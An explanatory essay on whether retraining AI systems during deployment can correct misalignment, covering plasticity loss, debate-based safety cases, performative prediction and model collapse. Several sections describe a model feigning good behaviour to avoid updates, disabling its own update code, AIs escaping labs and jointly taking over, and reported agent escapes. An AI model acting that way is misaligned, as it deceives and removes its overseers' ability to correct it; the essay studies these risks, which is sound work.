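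Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, used more natural data. They trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After every cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of each model learned Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight.

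Training on other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese at first, but eventually all of them began to learn it more slowly. The slowdown started after the first cycle for the model with 5 million weights and after the seventh for one with 83 million. Three of the smaller models also slowed down when trained on an even mix of the eight languages, so sudden changes of language cannot be the only cause.

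According to a formula that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling a model's size increases the number of tokens it can train on before it starts to decline by about 77%. They estimate that a model with a billion weights would start to decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens. For a model with 379 billion weights, the size of the largest K2-Horizon model, the formula gives about 240 trillion tokens, far more than the 17 trillion that model was trained on before post-training. This figure is only a rough indication, because the model is more than 1,000 times larger than any they tested. The decline they measured was also small, and differences between languages often hid it.

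These experiments weaken Christiano's case a little. A neural network trained by standard methods cannot keep learning forever, although a large one may continue for a long time, and researchers have found ways to slow the decline in learning ability.

Retraining can also go wrong because developers mix in old data to prevent forgetting, and some of that data is outdated after a shift. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, studied this problem in image models by changing the appearance of things the models had already learned to recognise. Their method detects such changes from the model's uncertainty, removes the outdated examples and adds a small number of new ones. It matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch with orders of magnitude less labelled data and computing. This could shorten the retraining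 delay, though a person still has to label the new examples correctly.

### Building a low-stakes deployment

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes how a company might apply Christiano's argument. Its example is a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. One copy advises staff but cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does research that would take people a week or two, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

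To get a training signal for work that people cannot easily judge, the company has two AI systems debate whether an answer is correct and rewards them according to a judge's verdict. The debates continue during deployment, and the company keeps retraining the AI with the same rewards. For the whole arrangement to be safe, four claims have to be true:

1. Training has taught the AI to debate about as well as it can.
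2. An AI that debates this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Online training keeps the error rate low as the work changes.
4. The AI cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

Christiano's argument supports the third claim. The first claim is a problem because training can reinforce only what an AI tries. If the AI deliberately avoided some high-reward strategies, more updates would not teach it to use them, and Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out. They do not think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety this way.

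The fourth claim depends on how the company sets up the work. Retraining more often reduces k but does not change ρ, the damage that one decision can do. In this plan, the isolated data centre and the regular resets are meant to keep ρ small. A single false result in the finished paper could still mislead the whole company, so the AI's work has to survive several separate debates before anyone uses it.

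## What if the first serious mistake cannot be undone?

When the shop's AI sends a bad email, the shop can apologise and the developers can retrain the AI. Retraining works here because people can notice the error and still change the AI afterwards. A mistake is irreversible if later retraining cannot undo its harm, either because the damage is permanent or because the mistake leaves nobody able to retrain the AI. The possibility of such mistakes is the main objection to relying on retraining. Christiano's low-stakes guarantee doesn't answer this objection because it assumes that such mistakes cannot happen.

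Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), describes three projects that nobody could rescue. As one reader of the essay observed, correction failed for a different reason in each:

- **Nobody saw the problem.** The Mars Observer space probe went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel vapour had leaked into its pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted.
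- **There was too little time.** French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest. In May 1940 the Germans came through before France could respond, and France fell.
- **The means of correction broke.** In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could receive no more updates.

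Viking 1 is the closest parallel to retraining, because an update made it impossible to send any more updates. The case doesn't show how often this would happen to an AI, and another reader thought more care before sending the update could have prevented the failure.

### Does the threat of retraining deter a misaligned AI?

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, which may differ from the one its developers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which Evan Hubinger co-wrote, explains why such a model might behave well during training. In its example, developers want a robot to go to corner A of a grid, but the robot's goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It plays five rounds, and the developers update it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in either of those rounds,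 the update makes it go to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both, it avoids that update and can reach B in the remaining three.

The robot's strategy works because the updates stop. Someone on a forum for alignment researchers asked whether the danger would shrink if the updates never stopped, and suspected that it would, because online training threatens to modify a misaligned model. Training can act faster than people who might shut the model down, and the model can recognise this threat more easily than the threat of shutdown. The robot example supports this up to a point. If an update followed every round, the robot could reach B only once and would gain nothing by waiting.

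Hubinger replied that online training does not make misaligned goals less likely. An AI that has learned from its first 999 decisions and now makes its 1,000th is in the same position as an AI that developers trained on 999 decisions and then deployed. The main difference is that ordinary training usually happens in a sandbox and online training does not, which makes online training more dangerous. The AI will learn from its 1,000th decision too, but this doesn't help if that decision caused an irreversible catastrophe.

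This comparison is correct for any single decision, but it leaves out an advantage of online training. The 1,000th decision usually resembles the 999th more closely than a decision made a year after release resembles anything in training. Hubinger's point matters most when the next decision is unlike all the earlier ones.

The questioner accepted that misaligned goals would be just as likely, but still thought the threat would discourage a model from acting on them. Hubinger agreed that it might, but he did not think delay was necessarily good, because a model that misbehaves early warns people while they can still recover. If the model waits for a better opportunity, they lose that warning, and he expected it to act against its developers eventually, even if it had to gamble. Deterrence therefore gives developers more time, which helps only if they use it to look for misaligned goals and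 don't treat the model's good behaviour as proof that it has none.

The threat also works only while the model expects it to last. Another person in the discussion described how a misaligned model could simply do what training rewards until it can delete the code that carries out the updates. Suppose the robot gets an update after every round, but in the third round it finds a switch that turns updates off. It can go to A twice, use the switch, and then go to B as often as it likes. Sabotage like this could be serious without being a catastrophe in itself, because it would stop people from correcting what came next.

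Hubinger thinks it is especially hard to remove the distribution shift between situations where a model cannot gain by turning against its developers and situations where it can. Online training may continue through that shift, but none of the earlier updates will have covered the new situations. An update may also teach a model what training looks like without changing its tendencies.

The two also disagreed about whether anyone could guarantee good behaviour in the worst case. The questioner doubted it and wanted more work on estimating probabilities. Hubinger thought it was possible if developers trained models against situations designed to expose bad behaviour and had tools to see what was happening inside the models.

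### Do misaligned goals need a gap between training and use?

In a separate exchange, Hubinger and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagreed about whether a misaligned inner goal depends on a gap between training and use. Wentworth proposed a thought experiment in which, before every action, developers could find the best possible weights for all the data so far. If the AI still behaved badly, he would blame the training objective, not a goal that had formed inside the model. He reasoned that a model learns to do its own searching because some information arrives only in use, after training has set the weights. If developers optimised the weights again when that information arrived, the model would have nothing left to search for.

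Hubinger answered with a simple form of online reinforcement learning. At each step *t* the model takes an action a_t and receives a reward r_t, and its weights θ then change as follows:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + r_t ∇ log P(a_t)

Here P(a_t) is the probability the model assigned to the action it took, so actions with high rewards become more likely. Standard reinforcement learning can use the same rule. Hubinger argued that if this rule produces a model with a misaligned goal there, it will also do so without a deployment stage. He made an exception for a model that behaves well only to avoid modification, because such a model might act differently if it knew that training would never end.

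Wentworth replied that he meant optimising the weights completely before every action, rather than taking one small step. Hubinger did not see how that could happen in a single step. But he agreed that if Wentworth meant the best possible policy for the given reward, any fault in that policy would come from the reward.

Much of this dispute is about what to call the problem. Hubinger has the stronger case on the practical question, because real online training, such as Cursor's, works in small steps and doesn't search for the best possible weights. Even Wentworth's ideal version would produce a dangerous AI if the reward encouraged the wrong thing.

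### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, from MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if it were misaligned. He thought people could solve alignment if they had 100 years and unlimited retries.

Developers can experiment on weaker AIs first, but Yudkowsky argues that these experiments differ from the real case because they are safe. He compares them to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explained the phrase "first critical try" in a comment on the essay. He said a try is "first" to the extent that it differs from everything before it, and "critical" if failure would be unacceptable.

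Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, links a first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", which is roughly the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He points out that a critical try is not always alarming. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, since the drinker could not learn from a fatal dose of poison, but poison is very unlikely. The engineers behind the first moon landing succeeded because they had learned enough from less dangerous work. AI developers can learn from experiments and from failures that don't end in disaster, including takeover attempts they catch. Carlsmith thinks the real concern is that these lessons may not be enough.

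He also asks whether AIs have to gain such an advantage at all, and distinguishes four forms of it. The last column of the table covers what retraining could contribute.

| Which AIs could disempower humanity | How people might prevent this situation | How much retraining could help |
|---|---|---|
| One AI acting alone | Make sure the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any single AI | Very little after the AI acts, because one success is enough |
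| Several AIs working together | Depend less on AIs to restrain other AIs, and prevent them from coordinating | Very little after they act together |
| Many AIs seeking power separately within a short time | This is harder, because preventing coordination is not enough | A little, if updates are very fast |
| Many AIs seeking power separately over a long time | Notice and correct each attempt before others add to it | Much more, because people have time between attempts |

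If one AI escapes from a laboratory and starts copying itself, people may have dealt with it by the time a second AI does the same in another country six months later, but they might not have if the second escapes within days. Carlsmith notes that AIs could act at almost the same time without any agreement, for example because a war gives them all a better chance of success, or because one AI's attempt encourages the others. Copies of one snapshot seem especially likely to react in the same way, since they have the same weights.

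Carlsmith wants people to ensure that no AI can ever take over by itself, and thinks this may be possible. He is less hopeful about preventing a group of AIs from taking over, because people would probably need other powerful AIs to restrain a very powerful one, and the AIs might be able to take over if they joined forces.

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether the AI faces the same problem. It may also get only one try at a takeover, and if it fails, people will know what it was willing to do. This is a fair point against the idea that people carry all the risk. But another reader doubted that a failed attempt would lead to lasting protection against the next one.

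### Five hundred small steps

Other critics reject the idea of a single decisive test. AI systems have become more capable rapidly but somewhat gradually, so these critics think developers will probably align many general AI systems before any system or group of systems becomes more powerful than humanity. An AI that took over would therefore come after many earlier attempts at alignment, each of which provided evidence about the next.

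Small steps can still be dangerous, though, because their risks accumulate, as rare failures do across many conversations. If each of 500 steps has a 0.1% risk of an irreversible disaster, assuming that all the earlier steps went well, the total risk is about 39%. Whether taking more and smaller steps would help depends on how the risk of each step changes with its size. In the table, AI power grows by the same amount in every case, and the middle column always has a risk of 0.1% per step.

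| Risk of each step | 50 large steps | 500 medium steps | 5,000 small steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same whatever its size | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| In proportion to its size | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| In proportion to the square of its size | 99% | 39% | 5% |

Dividing progress into smaller steps reduces the total risk only if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. In the first row, every step adds the same risk, so taking more, smaller steps increases the total. This could happen if any update, however minor, had some chance of disabling the systems that people use for correction, as the Viking update did. In the second row, step size makes almost no difference. Smaller steps help only in the third row, where a step one tenth the size carries a hundredth of the risk.

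The figures are invented, and 0.1% may be far too high or too low. The calculation also assumes that people learn nothing from the steps that go well. If all 500 steps depended on a single fact, such as whether one alignment method works, a 0.1% chance that it doesn't would make the total risk only 0.1%, because success at the first step would show that the method works.

If AI development continues indefinitely, the risk per step also has to fall over time, and one reader of Yudkowsky's essay worked out how quickly. If the risk is 10%/*n* at step *n*, so 10% at the first step and 5% at the second, the total risk reaches about 50% after 500 steps and keeps rising towards certainty. If it instead falls with the square of *n*, to 2.5% at the second step and 1.1% at the third, the total never exceeds about 16%.

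Sam Marks, an AI researcher who thinks Yudkowsky undervalues work with weaker AIs, expects a limited number of steps, ending either in a catastrophe or when people hand over to AIs that can manage the situation properly from then on. A reader objected that those AIs would keep building successors for a long time, and that each generation would have to be safe too.

Kokotajlo expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. He suggests that a single one, with the usual over-optimism of people about their own projects, might have a one-in-three chance of failure. Two independent tries would then fail with a probability of

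1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56%

He says he has no good way of calculating these chances. The tries also may not be independent. Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that later steps into dangerous situations are critical tries too, but that success at the first is evidence that the method works and gives people a safe AI that can help with the next. If this halved the risk of the second try, the total risk would fall from 56% to 44%.

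In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. His argument is a good reason not to treat 0.1% as a constant, but it does not show that developers will lower the risk quickly enough.

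### Is the risk falling fast enough?

Nobody has measured the risk of an irreversible disaster at each step. There is some evidence about how large the steps are and whether lessons from one carry over to the next.

A new model can be much stronger than the last even when a company builds new models often. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was markedly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Kokotajlo adds that companies tend to test many improvements separately and then combine them, so a new model can differ from its predecessor in several ways at once.

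AI that does AI research could make the steps larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far this was already happening in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that the published version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. People outside the company therefore have little basis for judging whether the steps are growing.

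Some lessons do carry over. Anthropic reduced Claude's bad behaviour in staged tests by training it to advise users on ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the tests. But although OpenAI recovered from the July 2026 escape, what it learned did not prevent another in September. Neither incident shows what a model would do if it could prevent its developers from recovering.

Developers can also find it harder to learn about a more capable AI. Carlsmith points out that they have fewer safe tests for it, because it has dangerous options in more situations. If an AI is good enough at hacking, developers may not be able to run it on most computers without risking an escape. In the *Appendices* to her essay about Alex, Cotra expects a takeover eventually even if developers test for unintended behaviour and change their training to remove it. She thinks they would have to switch to a strategy designed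 specifically to prevent a takeover.

Christiano, by contrast, expects people to learn a lot about alignment through trial and error. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he never denied this and that what matters is whether people will learn enough. Several readers of the exchange concluded that the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will still apply to stronger ones, a question that stories about space probes and wars cannot settle.

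Developers might improve the odds by making each step depend on what they have learned. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits on model capability and cross each limit only when their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but sees problems with the proposed measure, which is how well a model predicts text after pretraining. This measure is taken before reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone could miss dangerous skills that a model learns during reinforcement learning.

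Kokotajlo describes two other ways to improve the odds. Very realistic tests would make a critical try less like a first one, and several layers of monitoring and backup would make failure less likely to be final. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. If AI did more of the research while oversight stayed the same, the steps would probably be growing faster than people's ability to correct mistakes.

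## Can an AI change the world faster than retraining can follow?

When a shift comes from outside, as when the shop's customers began to ask about customs duties, developers can usually reduce an AI's errors by retraining it more often. This may not work when the AI itself causes the shift, because each new version can cause another. Researchers have studied this loop in theory and in experiments, mostly with models far simpler than the AIs in takeover stories.

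### A bank that changes its own borrowers

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a theory of models whose use changes the data they later learn from. In one example, a bank predicts which borrowers will default and charges risky-looking people a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on recent loans, the model learns from defaults that its own predictions helped to cause.

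The theory uses four terms:

- **The distribution map**, D(θ), gives the data that the world produces when the bank uses a model with settings θ.
- **The sensitivity**, ε, limits how strongly the data respond. If the settings change by some distance, the data move by at most ε times that distance.
- **Repeated retraining** means using a model, collecting the data that result, and switching to whichever model has the lowest average loss on those data.
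- **A stable point** is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it is already the best one for the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

The two letters on the right describe the loss, which the theorem assumes is shaped like a bowl with the best settings at the bottom. The strong convexity, γ, is the least the bowl curves upwards. The shallower the bowl, the further its lowest point moves when it is tilted slightly. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope can change when the data or the settings change. Moving the data by one unit therefore moves the best settings by at most β/γ, and moving the settings by one unit moves the data by at most ε. Each trip around the loop multiplies any difference by at most εβ/γ, so differences shrink with every retraining if this number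 is below 1.

Without the bowl shape, retraining may never settle, however small ε is. Perdomo and colleagues describe a loss that is a straight slope, so the best setting is always at one end of the allowed range, and retraining can jump from one end to the other forever.

A simplified bank shows what happens on each side of the limit. Its model makes a single prediction, θ, which is the percentage of borrowers who will default. If the bank predicted no defaults, 1% of borrowers would default, and each percentage point it predicts adds ε points to the true rate. The true rate is therefore

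1 + εθ

The loss is squared error, for which γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1. θ starts at 0, and each retraining sets it to the latest true rate.

| ε | Predictions after one, two and three retrainings | Where the predictions settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.9, 2.71 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64 | They never settle |

When ε is 0.5, each change in the prediction is half as large as the one before. When ε is 1.2, each is 20% larger.

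After three retrainings, the loop that will settle at 10 looks much like the one that will never settle, but the sizes of the changes distinguish them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that for a family of models that includes this one, the strength of the feedback can be calculated from three successive versions. In the last row it is (3.64 − 2.2)/(2.2 − 1) = 1.2. Developers could use this measurement as an early warning, but it becomes unreliable if something else is also changing the data.

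If the world responds more strongly to more capable AIs, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence* suggested, ε could grow with each generation. A loop that had always settled might then cross the limit.

### Stable but harmful

With ε = 0.5, the bank ends up with a model that correctly predicts a default rate of 2%, but half of those defaults would not have happened if the bank had predicted none. With ε = 1.2, the default rate in the formula grows without limit, but a real rate cannot exceed 100%. The loop would reach that cap at the 17th retraining and stop, with the model correctly predicting that everyone will default.

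Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces give no reason to change it. They write that a model can reduce its loss by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict.

If a model's influence is weak, its stable point is close to the model with the lowest possible loss. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data. When the influence is strong, a stable model can have the highest possible loss. A low loss only means that the predictions are accurate, so the bank's model can have a low loss while its borrowers fare badly.

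An AI could be stable in the same sense if it made people dependent on it and then correctly predicted that they would approve of its decisions. Retraining on their reactions would leave it unchanged.

### Keeping up with a runaway loop

In the bank example, the world responds fully before each retraining, but real responses are often slower. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes an earlier model in which the data move only part of the way towards their new state at each step. Suppose the bank's true default rate starts at 1%, ε is 1.2, and each day the rate moves a tenth of the way towards 1 + 1.2θ. The table compares two retraining schedules over 90 days.

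| How often the bank retrains | Default rate after 90 days | Error just before the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 31% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Every 30 days | 5% | 1.6 percentage points |

The bank that retrains daily has the more accurate model throughout, but its borrowers do much worse. Each update raises the predicted default rate, which raises the actual default rate, and with daily updates this happens 90 times instead of three.

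Retraining can therefore keep up with a shift that the model's own predictions cause and still make it worse. If ε were below 1, frequent updates would only bring the loop to its stable point sooner. When ε is above 1, the bank has to reduce the effect of its predictions on borrowers, for example by limiting the extra interest it charges.

### Results that need fewer assumptions

The original theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss is not bowl-shaped as a function of their weights. But the loss is often bowl-shaped as a function of their predictions, as with squared error. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) used this in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* to prove that retraining brings a sufficiently flexible network close to a stable point. Their proof assumes that the predictions affect the data only weakly, and that training finds the best available network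 each time.

One experiment tested this with a small network that predicted loan defaults from real credit records. In the simulation, applicants likely to be rejected changed details that are easy to manipulate, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled, as expected, in the cases the theorem covers.

The theorem covers neural networks, but it requires a stricter condition on the world. A model can make existing kinds of cases more or less common, but it must not create kinds that could not have occurred before. This excludes much of what matters in takeover stories, where an AI invents a new technology or gains access to something it has never controlled.

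Hardt removes the limit on how strongly a model can influence its data. He assumes instead that part of the outcome, which he calls the stable signal, does not depend on the model. He also adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, the bank's update becomes

θ_(t+1) = (1 + εθ_t)/(1 + δ)

With ε = 1.2 and δ = 1, the predictions go from 0.5% to 0.8% to 0.98% and level off at 1.25% instead of growing without limit. But the penalty stops the growth by making the model permanently underestimate defaults. When the bank predicts 1.25%, the true rate is 2.5%.

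Hardt accepts that the absolute numbers can be wrong but argues that retraining can still get the rankings right. In his example, clicks on a platform depend 90% on how prominently the model displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality. Retraining eventually ranks items by quality, although it could take about 22 retrainings to reduce the ranking error to a tenth. This is encouraging as long as quality is independent of the model. An AI that changed what people value would change the signal meant to correct it. Hardt's proof also excludes entirely new kinds of inputs.

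Farina and Perdomo make no assumption about how the world responds. Suppose drivers crowd onto a road when an app predicts light traffic and avoid it when the app predicts heavy traffic. If developers retrain the app on only the latest data, its predictions alternate between light and heavy forever, and no single stable model exists. If they retrain it on all the data so far, its predictions settle near the middle.

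In general, Farina and Perdomo take any learner whose average regret shrinks towards zero and choose at random among all the versions it has produced. They prove that this mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture produced. With T versions, the remaining gap is at most

regret/T

The result also holds when every earlier version still affects the world, or when several companies' models influence the same people. An earlier guarantee for several companies required the square root of the sum of their squared feedback strengths to be below 1. Four companies with a strength of 0.6 each would meet that condition alone, but their combined value is 1.2.

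This result is the most general, but its guarantee is the weakest. It compares the mixture only with other models facing the same data, so a bank whose borrowers all default could still satisfy it. It also requires a learner with low regret, and nobody has proved that large neural networks have low regret.

### Learners that gain by changing their inputs

The bank's model changes its borrowers only as a side effect. Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners would change their inputs when doing so improved their scores, even if the training method was meant to ignore that benefit.

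In one test, a learner repeatedly chose between two actions. "Cooperating" reduced its immediate reward by half a point but raised its reward at the next step by one point. The researchers trained it to consider only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated, and simple learners behaved as intended.

The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. A learner that had improved its own future conditions scored higher when the program chose which learners to copy, so this selection rewarded a long-term strategy that each learner's own training didn't reward.

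Cooperation also arose without selection. In three of five runs with Q-learning, another common method, a single learner cooperated about 80–90% of the time. Its current action tended to match its previous one, so it wrongly credited its current cooperation with the reward that its previous cooperation had earned.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. Showing readers an article made them more interested in that topic, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the program's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove some types of reader away faster. The audience typically ended up with only one type of reader. The extra change appeared only in programs that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner must be fairly capable to exploit such an opportunity.

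The researchers tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. AI developers could move models between groups of users, but they can't give each model a separate copy of the world.

These environments were small and artificial, and the researchers built the opportunities into them. The lesson about selection may still apply to larger models. If a company tries several versions of an assistant on real users and keeps the most successful, the company may favour a version that has changed its users.

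### Training on text that models wrote

Language models also change their future training data more directly, because people publish the text they generate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) drew wide attention to model collapse, the danger that models degrade when trained on such text.

Each new model learns from a limited sample of the previous model's text. If the sample leaves out something rare, a model trained only on that sample may never learn it, and neither may its successors. Small errors can also accumulate. In an early version of their study, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. The error rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the original model's. Later models mostly produced typical text, but they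 also began to write things the original would never have written.

Researchers disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they use the term for different problems. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. Its creators called this collapse because the error had increased, but another team disagreed because the increase had stopped.

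This explains two results that seem to contradict each other. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving with more data when as little as 0.1% of its training data is model-written. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse doesn't occur when developers keep the original human data and add model-written data to it. Both can be right because a model's error can stop falling without growing out of control.

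Training each model only on its predecessor's output makes collapse inevitable, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that developers do not work that way, since existing internet data remains available after a model is trained. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes two main remedies, keeping the old data and adding new real data in every round.

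Hardt calculated how much fresh data is enough in an idealised case with unlimited data and perfect training. Let P* be the correct probabilities for the next word, P_t the model's probabilities after t rounds, and λ the share of the next training set that the model wrote. Then

P_(t+1) − P* = λ(P_t − P*)

If 10% of the data is fresh, λ is 0.9, so each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the error halves in about seven rounds. The error can still shrink toward zero if the fresh share falls over time, as long as it doesn't fall too fast. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would eventually remove all of the error, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on would not.

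Keeping all the earlier data makes correction much slower, because the old mistakes stay in the training set. If 10% of each addition is fresh, the error after *t* rounds is roughly proportional to

t^(−0.1)

To halve it again, developers would need about 1,000 times as many rounds as they had already completed. A large archive therefore protects a model from forgetting but also makes old errors harder to remove.

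Schaeffer and colleagues consider a total collapse of future models unlikely, but they expect some rare material to disappear. That material could be important for safety because it includes accounts of unusual situations where a model's usual habits are wrong. An archive of human writing also cannot describe conditions that an AI has just created. Developers need fresh observations of those conditions from sources the AI has not influenced.

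### Comparing the rates for advanced AI

Nobody has measured how strongly the world would respond to an AI much more capable than people. But several things would tend to speed up the shift it causes:

- **Copies and speed.** In the day between two updates, the copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* could do about 41,000 years of human thinking.
- **Inventions.** A new technique can create situations with no earlier examples, much as human inventions changed living conditions faster than natural selection could respond.

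Other things limit how quickly developers can correct the AI:

- **Slow feedback.** Some harm, such as that from a hidden flaw in Composer's code, appears only after months.
- **Human judgement.** People may need time to understand an unfamiliar action before they can score it.
- **Testing.** Careful tests can take longer than the time between updates.

An optimist could reply that AI will also speed up correction. AI can write training code, search records for suspicious behaviour and help people check difficult work. If AI made both the shift and the correction ten times faster, developers would be no further behind than before.

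This works only if AI can speed up every part of the correction. Suppose the world shifts by one unit a day and correcting the AI takes 30 days, so the uncorrected shift is 30 units. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if AI speeds up the shift and either the whole correction or only 20 days of it. In the second case, the remaining 10 days depend on people and events.

| AI speeds up work by | Uncorrected shift if it speeds up the whole correction | Uncorrected shift if 10 days cannot be shortened |
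|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 30 | 30 |
| 10 times | 30 | 120 |
| 100 times | 30 | 1,020 |

The last column may be too pessimistic, because parts of the shift can be slow too. It takes time to build factories, run medical trials and get people to adopt new products. These delays would give developers time to respond to many physical changes, but they would help less with hacking, software and AI research, where an AI can quickly see and use the results of its work. In OpenAI's September incident, for example, people knew about the agent's escape long before they managed to stop it.

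AI overseers could shorten the ten days by replacing some human judgement, but they might share the mistakes of the AI they are checking. Suppose people supply correct judgements for 1% of the training data, and AI overseers supply the other 99% and repeat the current model's errors. By Hardt's formula, each round of training removes only 1% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes about 69 rounds. Overseers that make different mistakes would do better, but developers would need an independent way to check that the mistakes are different.

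Developers can also slow the shift. They can run fewer copies, restrict what the AI controls, or wait for results before letting it continue. In the last row of the table, they could keep the uncorrected shift at 30 units by limiting the AI to about 3% of the changes it could otherwise make. That would be a large sacrifice for a company with a competitor close behind, like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

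## What does human evolution show about a learner that remakes its surroundings?

Humans are the only known learners whose discoveries changed their surroundings faster than the process that shaped them could respond. Yudkowsky and Soares both use human evolution to argue that an AI's goals will not survive a large jump in its abilities. Their comparison already includes continual learning, because natural selection is still changing which genes are common through births and deaths. It is easily misread as a story about training and deployment, in which selection trained our ancestors in Africa and then released them into the modern world.

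### Sweet food and contraception

The usual argument has four steps:

1. A gene becomes more common when the people who carry it leave more surviving descendants than others do.
2. Over a very long time, this process gave our ancestors drives such as hunger, a taste for sugar and sexual desire. In the conditions of the time, people who followed these drives tended to survive and have children.
3. People then invented things like ice cream and reliable contraception, which satisfy the drives without leading to more children.
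4. These inventions arrived much faster than selection could change the drives.

In this argument, the drives are proxy goals and the inventions are a shift that humans made themselves. Soares, whom Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, adds that people who learned why evolution gave them appetites did not start eating and having sex in order to spread their genes. Byrnes remarks that people with that goal would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

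Selection continued throughout this period. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) studied DNA from 15,836 ancient people and 6,438 modern ones and found 479 places in the genome where selection had consistently favoured one variant over another, mostly by about 1% or less. Selection on immune traits grew stronger in the Bronze Age, perhaps because people ate new foods, lived in larger groups and kept animals close by. Selection also changed direction. A variant that greatly raises tuberculosis risk in people with two copies rose in frequency from about 0% to 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3%.

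If human drives no longer fit human conditions, the reason is therefore that the updates are slow and weak, since they never ended.

### How selection caught up with milk

Sometimes selection does follow a cultural change. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning. Many people now keep that ability for life, a trait called lactase persistence. *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, a 2022 study of ancient DNA and of milk fat in old pottery, traces how the trait evolved.

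People in what is now Turkey were using milk in the seventh millennium BC, and the first farmers brought dairying to Europe. The earliest known carrier of the main European variant for lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult, lived around 4700–4600 BC, but the variant became common only by about 2000 BC. Its spread was largely complete in some places by the Middle Ages. *Ancient DNA Analysis Reveals High Frequency of European Lactase Persistence Allele* found the trait in 72% of people in medieval Germany, about the same as today.

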